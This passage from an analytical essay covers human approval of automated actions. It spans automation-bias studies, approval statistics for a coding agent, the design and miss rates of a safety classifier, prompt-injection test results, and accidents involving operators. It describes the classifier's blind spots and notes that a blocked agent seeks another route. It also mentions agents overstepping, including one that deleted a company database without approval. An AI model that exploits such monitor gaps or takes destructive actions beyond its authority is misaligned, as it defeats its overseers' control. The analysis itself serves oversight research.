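Simply telling people to check an automated aid does little. In a second flight experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Some received the usual training, some were told they must verify every instruction from the aid, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of each group also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

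Neither the word "Verify", the order to verify, nor the second person made a measurable difference. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed fewer false instructions (43%, against 64% with the usual training) but made no fewer omission errors. A warning label evidently doesn't work like a real check, although each combination of conditions had few crews, so the experiment could have missed small benefits.

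A second approver may help more if the two work separately. People tend to make less effort on a shared task, and each member of a pair may leave the checking to the other. If two approvers each caught 14% of wrong deletions independently, and either could refuse, they would catch about 26%. They would also refuse almost twice as many correct deletions as one approver would. If both relied on the same misleading description, the second might catch almost nothing that the first missed.

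The effect of rarity on detection has proved hard to counteract. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only one change increased detection of rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards made people quicker and more accurate at finding rare targets, although rarity still had the stronger effect.

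A company could imitate the bursts by planting harmless test prompts and telling approvers when they had missed one. The evidence for planted cases is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the low-prevalence effect "particularly stubborn".

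A third group in Yan's experiment set rules before any prompt appeared, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only 40% of the excessive actions. After adjustment, its difference from the group asked to approve each action individually was 20 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 32).

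The rules failed mainly because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, against 40% in the group without rules. Stricter people may have chosen "never" and so not seen those prompts, which could explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because the group blocked less even when the "never" rules were counted. Yan also recruited extra participants for this group alone, which weakens the comparison. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so an approver's feeling of control is poor evidence of protection.

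Setting a general rule is different from judging a particular case in writing before seeing the agent's answer. An approver who was asked whether another copy of the folder existed, before the agent called it "spare", might notice that they didn't know. Yan's experiment doesn't test this practice, so its result is no reason to reject it.

Interviews and surveys can suggest other designs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making an action's consequences and reversibility clearer, and warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. The recommendation is sensible, but the study doesn't measure whether following it raises catch rates. Evidence about explanations conflicts. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 update found that people gained more from AI that explained itself. The update's result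 is a correlation across experiments, so other differences between them could account for it.

### Whether responsibility makes people careful

Approvers may check more if they know they will have to answer for mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 and found less automation bias when they held people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated battle. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

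Results with professional pilots are less encouraging. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But when they imposed accountability on pilots in an experiment, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots may already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter's instructions add little. Alternatively, people may describe themselves as accountable because they are already careful.

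The students in the first flight experiment showed the reverse pattern. Those who said the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its false instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. They answered after the task, so some may have been explaining their mistakes in hindsight.

Accountability can also lower people's confidence without making them more accurate. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) found this in two experiments in which people had to justify their judgements on randomly chosen trials. The participants didn't seem to think about the problem differently on those trials. An approver who fears blame might refuse more requests of every kind. Refusing a request about a folder would do little harm, but refusing could be dangerous if the agent were asking to shut down an overheating machine.

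Accountability seems most likely to help when people know about it beforehand and have something reliable to check. A line in the terms of service that makes users responsible for what they approve gives them neither time nor a second source of information, and many may never read it. If they don't, the line exposes them to more blame without giving them much chance to be more careful.

Teaching students about automation errors led them to follow about a third fewer false instructions. If accountability reduced wrong approvals by the same proportion among Anthropic's testers, their catch rate would rise from 13.6% to about 42%. They would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands and be held responsible for them.

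## Approval records from systems in use

Experimenters can measure how often people catch bad proposals because they know which proposals are bad. In working systems, people have their own files, patients or cases at stake, but nobody has marked the bad proposals in advance. Most records from these systems therefore show how often people approved proposals, but not whether they were right to approve them.

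### Nearly every command approved

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post gave a figure of 93%. Neither post gives the period covered or the number of prompts counted. Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading, although it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe and routine.

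If r is the share of proposals that are bad, c the catch rate and f the share of good proposals that people refuse, then

approval rate = 1 − rc − (1 − r)f

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is bad. A careful approver might catch 90% of the bad ones and refuse 2.9% of the good ones, perhaps because the approver would have done the job differently. An inattentive approver might catch 5% of the bad ones and refuse 3% of the good ones. Both approve 97.0% of all proposals.

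When people refuse 3% of proposals, their catch rate can't exceed 3% divided by the share of proposals that are bad. If 10% of proposals were bad, for example, users could be catching at most 30% of them. But bad proposals are probably much rarer than 3%, in which case users could be catching all of them. To find the catch rate, someone has to plant bad proposals, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, or go back through the record and mark the bad proposals.

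The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. The refusal rate more than halved, which could mean that users became careless or that newer models proposed fewer things worth refusing. The mix of people answering prompts may also have changed, since anyone who turned the prompts off was no longer counted.

### Why people reject more plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic concludes that people scrutinise plans more closely than commands. The gap in rejection rates counts against the idea that users are simply tired of dialogue boxes. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that if doctors dismissed every type of hospital software warning at a similar rate, that would be stronger evidence of fatigue.

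However, plans may also deserve more refusals than the commands that carry them out. Someone who asks for more disk space might get a plan to delete photographs, videos and old installers, but want to delete only the installers. Once they have corrected the plan, the commands should rarely surprise them, so even an attentive person would approve nearly every command.

People may also reject a plan to get a better draft before any work has begun, whereas refusing a command interrupts work in progress. Plans are usually easier to read than shell commands. And people who ask for a plan may be those who already intended to check it.

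A test could separate these explanations by planting the same mistake in a plan for some users and in a command for others. If people caught it more often in the plan, designers would have good reason to list permanent deletions there. A command would still need its own check if the agent learned something new after the user approved the plan, such as that a folder was a pointer to live files.

### Actions that never produce a prompt

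The 97% figure covers only prompts that appeared. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% who allow any use of an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive as the first, because the agent can write a script that deletes files and run it under the rule.

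At some point, 62% of users had bypassed the permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

People seem to approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined users who had signed up since September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user stops it. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work.

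That is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. A model sorted 500,000 of them by reason. In the largest group, at 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. According to the study, experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. A user who is only monitoring will rarely be quick enough to stop a single delete command.

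In the same study, Anthropic used a model to classify 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because the model sometimes classified a person as involved when none was. Involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible.

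Anthropic argues from these findings that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The data show that experienced users stop approving each step, but don't show that they come to less harm as a result. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would avoid much of the friction. If about 0.8% of actions are irreversible, users would get about one prompt in every 125 actions, provided that the software could recognise the irreversible ones.

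### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in manually approved sessions with harm in auto mode, where a classifier checks the agent's actions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

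Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a company's live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%, and Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flags each kind. Auto mode would have the higher overall rate of serious harm if its sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, perhaps because a blocked command looks alarming even though it did nothing. For example, if the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 manual sessions per 10,000 and 7.2 auto mode sessions per 10,000.

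Users had also chosen their own mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, describes an engineer who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more work where mistakes can be serious, and will show more serious harm even if both kinds of check are equally good. Auto mode sessions may also run longer, which would give the agent more chances to go wrong and could bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

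Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions either. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size with 100 flagged sessions in each mode, but would be unlikely to with 500. The model's grades and the restriction to people willing to share their data add uncertainty. Randomly assigning new accounts to a mode and counting harm across all their sessions would be far more convincing.

### Doctors who override drug warnings

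Hospital software has recorded similar clicks for more than twenty years. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that the dose is too high, or that it interacts with another drug. The doctor can then change the order or override the warning. An override rejects the software's advice, so it is not a sign of automation bias.

Doctors override most drug interaction warnings. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found an average override rate of 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a newer review that had not yet been peer reviewed, puts the average at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

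In some of this research, pharmacists or doctors review the patient's chart afterwards and decide whether each override was appropriate. The records of coding agents don't include such a judgement. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The table shows the lowest and highest figures among the individual studies they list, which don't always match the ranges in their summary.

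| Warning about | Warnings overridden | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement. In one study, doctors in intensive care overrode 92% of interaction warnings, and reviewers agreed with 82% of those decisions. In another, doctors treating outpatients overrode only 60%, but reviewers agreed with just 12%. The studies used different criteria, so some of this difference may reflect how the reviewers judged the overrides. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with the share of inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90%.

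When doctors override most warnings, the problem is often the warnings themselves. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 warnings that one hospital's software had classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of the cases they reviewed. Almost half of the warnings concerned the same combination of two kinds of blood thinner. Still, if the reviewed cases were typical, pharmacists would have recommended a change for about 1,100 of the overrides.

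In the review by Poly and colleagues, five studies examined patient outcomes, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs.

Despite this, researchers usually report the override rate alone. Of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, ten reported it and only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses, after allowing for other causes. Developers of coding agents could apply the same measure by having experts mark a sample of real prompts every few months.

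### Judges who depart from risk scores

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a score estimating the risk that the person will miss court or be arrested again. Judges reject this advice far more often than programmers reject commands. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that New York City's assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. Judges followed that recommendation about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones.

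Judges also differ widely in how often they follow recommendations to release. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, 15% of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time.

It is hard to tell whether these departures improve decisions, because a defendant who stays in jail cannot miss court or reoffend on release. Approval records have the same gap, since nobody learns whether a command that the user refused would have done damage. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, offers a partial solution. For each judge in one city, it estimates how many released defendants would have missed court or reoffended if the algorithm had chosen whom to release and had released the same share of defendants as the judge.

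Judges in one city overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). On average, the misconduct rate among defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the score left out, such as drug problems.

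But a randomised trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that seeing a risk score didn't make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate. The trial involved one judge, who may have resembled the better 10%. The scores are also weak predictors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review in which the AUROC of pretrial scores was only 0.64 to 0.73 (guessing gives 0.5). They conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that there is little evidence about when overrides help.

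How often judges agree with the score also depends on public scrutiny. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct changed little, so their decisions were not noticeably better.

### From asking to automatic checks

Anthropic responded to its own figures by asking people less often. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced a similar change for most of its other Claude apps.

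According to Anthropic, auto mode allows without a check any edits inside the project folder and harmless actions such as reading a file. A classifier examines everything else. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a second pass reasons about anything the first one flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software refers the matter to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Auto mode also ignores the broadest standing rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier.

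The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This stops the agent from persuading the classifier to approve a command. In the folder example, the classifier could judge whether the user had authorised a deletion, but it couldn't see the result of comparing the files, so it couldn't judge whether a second copy existed.

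When Anthropic tested the classifier on records from its own staff, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It might likewise treat "free some disk space" as permission to delete the photographs.

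A block can also be a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure if sessions were about that long.

Still, a filter of this kind could make human attention more useful. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 17% of the actions that the classifier blocks would be dangerous. A person who reviewed only those should catch dangerous actions much more easily, but would not see the ones that the filter wrongly lets through. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a similar prototype before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

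OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks that hid instructions in web pages and files succeeded 5.83% of the time against Codex with Auto-review and 19.03% without it. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the newest Claude models with their checks bypassed, so Claude Code's result reflects the models much more than the classifier. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

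When people approve commands themselves, one person's lapse usually affects one project. A flaw in a shared classifier exposes every user at once, and an attacker who finds a way past the classifier can reuse it. The maker also decides how many missed dangers to accept in exchange for fewer interruptions. The first pass of Anthropic's classifier missed 6.6% of real oversteps but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second pass cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That may suit a programmer working on a test copy, but not someone managing a hospital's records. Users can adjust the rules, though many will probably keep the defaults.

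If Cane is right that the power to refuse brings a duty to check, much of that duty now belongs to the maker. Users still share it, however. Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and an engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." In auto mode, that responsibility can extend to the consequences of actions the user had no chance to refuse.

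## Accidents with a person in the loop

Approval logs rarely show which approvals led to harm, but accident investigators start from a known harm and work backwards. The best investigations establish what the machine had concluded, what it showed the person, and how long the person had to act. The best-documented cases involve vehicles and weapons, not software agents. The case most like a person confirming an agent's action is a missile launch in the 2003 Iraq war, in which a crew had to decide whether to fire at a target that a computer had identified.

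### A missile crew with one minute to decide

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot surface-to-air missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. Both airmen died. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent also met them. The inquiry thought the army should have used much narrower criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq.

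The crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The summary doesn't mention any indication of how closely the target fitted the criteria or what else it might be. The crew had about one minute to decide.

Their one other source of information was IFF (identification friend or foe), a system that sends a signal to an aircraft, which replies automatically if it is friendly. The Tornado didn't reply. Its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure. The cockpit instruments didn't show the fault, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF.

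The computer had already used the missing reply as one of its criteria. Anyone in the crew who took the silence as independent support for the symbol would have counted the same evidence twice, like the agent that repeats its file check. The silence was also weaker evidence because the battery had not loaded the codes for unencrypted IFF, which coalition aircraft used as well as the encrypted form. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. They may have made no difference that night, since a power failure could have silenced both forms.

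Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But if the target had been a missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew, so holding fire was not a safe default in the way that leaving a folder alone usually is. The army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. This crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

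The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence by the crew and that nobody had faced charges or discipline. It attributes the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty IFF. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery and its rules. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

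### A safety driver the car did not alert in time

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Her role was to monitor the car, which never prompted her to approve anything. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

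| Seconds before impact | Label the software gave the woman | Path the software predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
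| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software labelled each object and predicted its path from its past positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along it. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the woman as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

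The timeline gives one label at a time without probabilities, so it doesn't show the software's confidence in each one. But the label changed several times in four seconds, which was itself a sign of uncertainty, and the car continued at about 44 mph as though each new label were certain.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second, to avoid violent stops for false alarms. During that second, the software could recheck the hazard or the driver could take over, but the software didn't alert her. The car travelled about 60 feet in that time. After the delay, the design allowed maximum braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually.

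The alert came far too late, so the driver could have learned of the danger only by watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The driver looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone.

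The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak oversight of its drivers. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was in control, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, its braking system avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, although an independent track test gave similar results.

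About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the drivers but rarely checked the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, it identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone rule and dismissed half of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. Uber knew that some drivers were looking at their phones, yet it relied on a single driver's attention to make up for the limits it had put on braking.

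The NTSB doesn't decide legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability in 2019 but left open the possibility of charging the driver, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019). In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

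### A jury that divided the blame

In a civil case, a jury can divide responsibility between the operator and the maker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he reached for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, the jury in Benavides v. Tesla assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee (Claims Journal, 2026).

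A verdict of this kind doesn't establish what the car had detected or how sure it was. The argument was about what Tesla should have built and what it had led drivers to believe. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

- a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system
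- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

The brief's reply is that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that McGee had overridden the car's assistance by pressing the accelerator. The second point is stronger, because a driver pressing the accelerator is actively commanding the car rather than failing to veto its decision.

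The plaintiffs respond that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was, according to Curley (2026) in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video that told viewers the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged. Such claims bear on this crash only if they shaped what McGee expected the car to do when he looked away, which vehicle logs cannot show.

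The verdict requires Tesla to pay $243 million, of which $200 million is punitive damages, so the division into 33% and 67% affects only the remaining $43 million or so. Those percentages may not stand, because Tesla appealed after a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. In November 2026 it was still asking the appeals court to throw the verdict out, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

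The percentages of fault that a jury assigns don't measure causation alone. Tests and simulations of the Tempe crash suggest that an attentive driver, the Volvo's own automatic braking, or software that remembered the pedestrian's earlier positions would each probably have prevented her death. Each failure was decisive in that sense, so the physical evidence gives no basis for attributing a third of the death to any one of them. A jury that sets percentages is judging how badly each party behaved as well as what each contributed.

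### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people tend to blame the operator of an automated system even if the operator had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology's reputation. She covers public perceptions of blame, mainly in the American press, and leaves out theories of legal liability.

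One of her main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off part of the water supply that cooled the reactor, and the plant shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators couldn't read the cooling water level directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

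Early headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission recognised systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish points out that managers had known about the troublesome pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and that the designers had not given operators the readings they needed.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots and withdrew some of the usual protections. One pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid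 again and the warning returned, which made the correct action seem like a mistake. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

The French investigators described a combination of causes, including the design of the warnings and the pilots' training. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

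Elish gives the Therac-25 as an exception to the pattern of operators taking the blame. This radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A software fault made it report that it had delivered no dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. Elish suggests that the manufacturer was blamed because the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault and because the facts emerged slowly, after months of inquiry. MIT Technology Review's summary of her work, that operators "still bear most of the blame", leaves this exception out.

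She also relied on a few famous accidents and selected headlines, which show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. To measure that, someone would have to rate the operators' control in a large sample of accidents without looking at the press coverage, and then compare the ratings with the coverage.

### Where blame exceeded control

The operators at Three Mile Island lacked information. They had enough control to switch off the emergency pumps, and would have done less damage with less control, so "limited control" doesn't quite describe what went wrong. The distinction matters for confirmation because an approver always has the power to refuse. If control were the only test, approvers would be fully to blame for every mistaken approval. A fairer test is whether the approver could have discovered the mistake with the information and time available.

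On this test, the Patriot crew deserve little blame. Their screen showed a missile, the only check they could make agreed, and they had a minute to decide. The investigators didn't blame them, so the case doesn't fit Elish's pattern. But they reported no discipline for anyone else either, including whoever chose the broad criteria, so protecting the operator doesn't ensure that someone with more control will be held responsible.

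The Tempe driver was not merely a scapegoat, because she could have discovered the danger by looking through the windscreen. The NTSB says that people are very poor at monitoring automation for rare failures. Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. That would be a good excuse for a driver who was watching the road and reacted a second late, but she had put on a television show.

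Yet her negligence doesn't account for Uber's choices. Uber decided that the car would give no warning when it detected an emergency, that it would drive without the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and that nobody would sit beside her. Prosecutors charged only the driver, although the company had much more control over how dangerous a moment's inattention would be. Arizona did suspend Uber's testing, and Uber closed its operation in Tempe. "Crumple zone" is therefore a fair description of how criminal blame was assigned, but only if it doesn't imply that the driver was innocent.

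McGee was also plainly negligent, by both sides' accounts. The jury still assigned a third of the responsibility to the maker, so an operator's obvious fault doesn't always protect the company. The Air France pilots' responsibility is harder to judge. Recovering from a stall is basic flying, and Elish accepts that they should have had enough knowledge and time to do it. But the stall warning sounded when they responded correctly, and few people could have worked out why in the middle of an emergency.

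In the folder case, an approver who could have opened the folder and looked for the second copy, but watched television instead, would resemble the Tempe driver. An approver who saw only the words "spare copy" and couldn't inspect the disk would be closer to the Patriot crew. This approver would have less excuse than the crew, though, because someone who can't check and can safely refuse has a good reason to refuse, whereas the crew faced a possible missile.

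### Software accidents and missing evidence

Accidents with software agents are harder to judge because the records are usually worse. If the PocketOS agent was right that its instructions ruled out unrequested destructive commands, nobody had approved the deletion of the company's database. But the agent had the access needed to delete it, and a critic could say that anyone who lets an agent have such access has accepted the risk. Outsiders don't have the records to determine what the company had authorised.

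In Tempe, the NTSB could check the driver's account against electronic records. She said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed she hadn't touched it, and the streaming companies' records showed what was playing on her phone. A comparable record for a software agent would include the exact text of the confirmation prompt, any estimate of risk the agent had made, the permission rules in force and who had set them, and how long the person took to answer.

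Even an excellent accident report can't show how often people prevent harm, because stopped actions are rarely investigated. Suppose an agent at each of two companies proposes 100 wrong deletions, and approvers refuse 90 at the first company and ten at the second. Investigators would have ten losses to examine at the first company and 90 at the second, but any single report from either company would describe a person approving a wrong deletion that an agent had proposed.

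Uber's own crash figures leave out cases where an operator avoided a crash entirely. The company recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its self-driving test cars between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the death in Tempe. In one of them, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. If the operator had missed the parked car too, a list of crashes would not have included the intervention.

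Records of near misses could fill part of the gap. After an operator took over from an Uber test car, the tablet offered a button for marking the situation as potentially hazardous. Some operators will have reacted to a danger that the car would have handled, but engineers could estimate how many takeovers prevented a crash by simulating what the car would have done next, as Uber did with new software after the Tempe crash. The makers of coding agents could similarly review the commands that users refused. If a user refused to let an agent delete a folder, for example, a later search for a second copy would show whether the refusal had saved anything.

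## Measuring the approver's share of responsibility

The jury in the Tesla case had no formula for dividing responsibility between the driver and the maker. Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed one for causal responsibility. Their responsibility quantification model, or ResQu, calculates the person's share of what a person and a machine do together. Other researchers have measured how responsible people feel and how much onlookers blame them, and both can differ from the calculated share. An approver might have almost no influence on an outcome, feel little responsibility for it, and still get most of the blame.

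### Influence as remaining uncertainty

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

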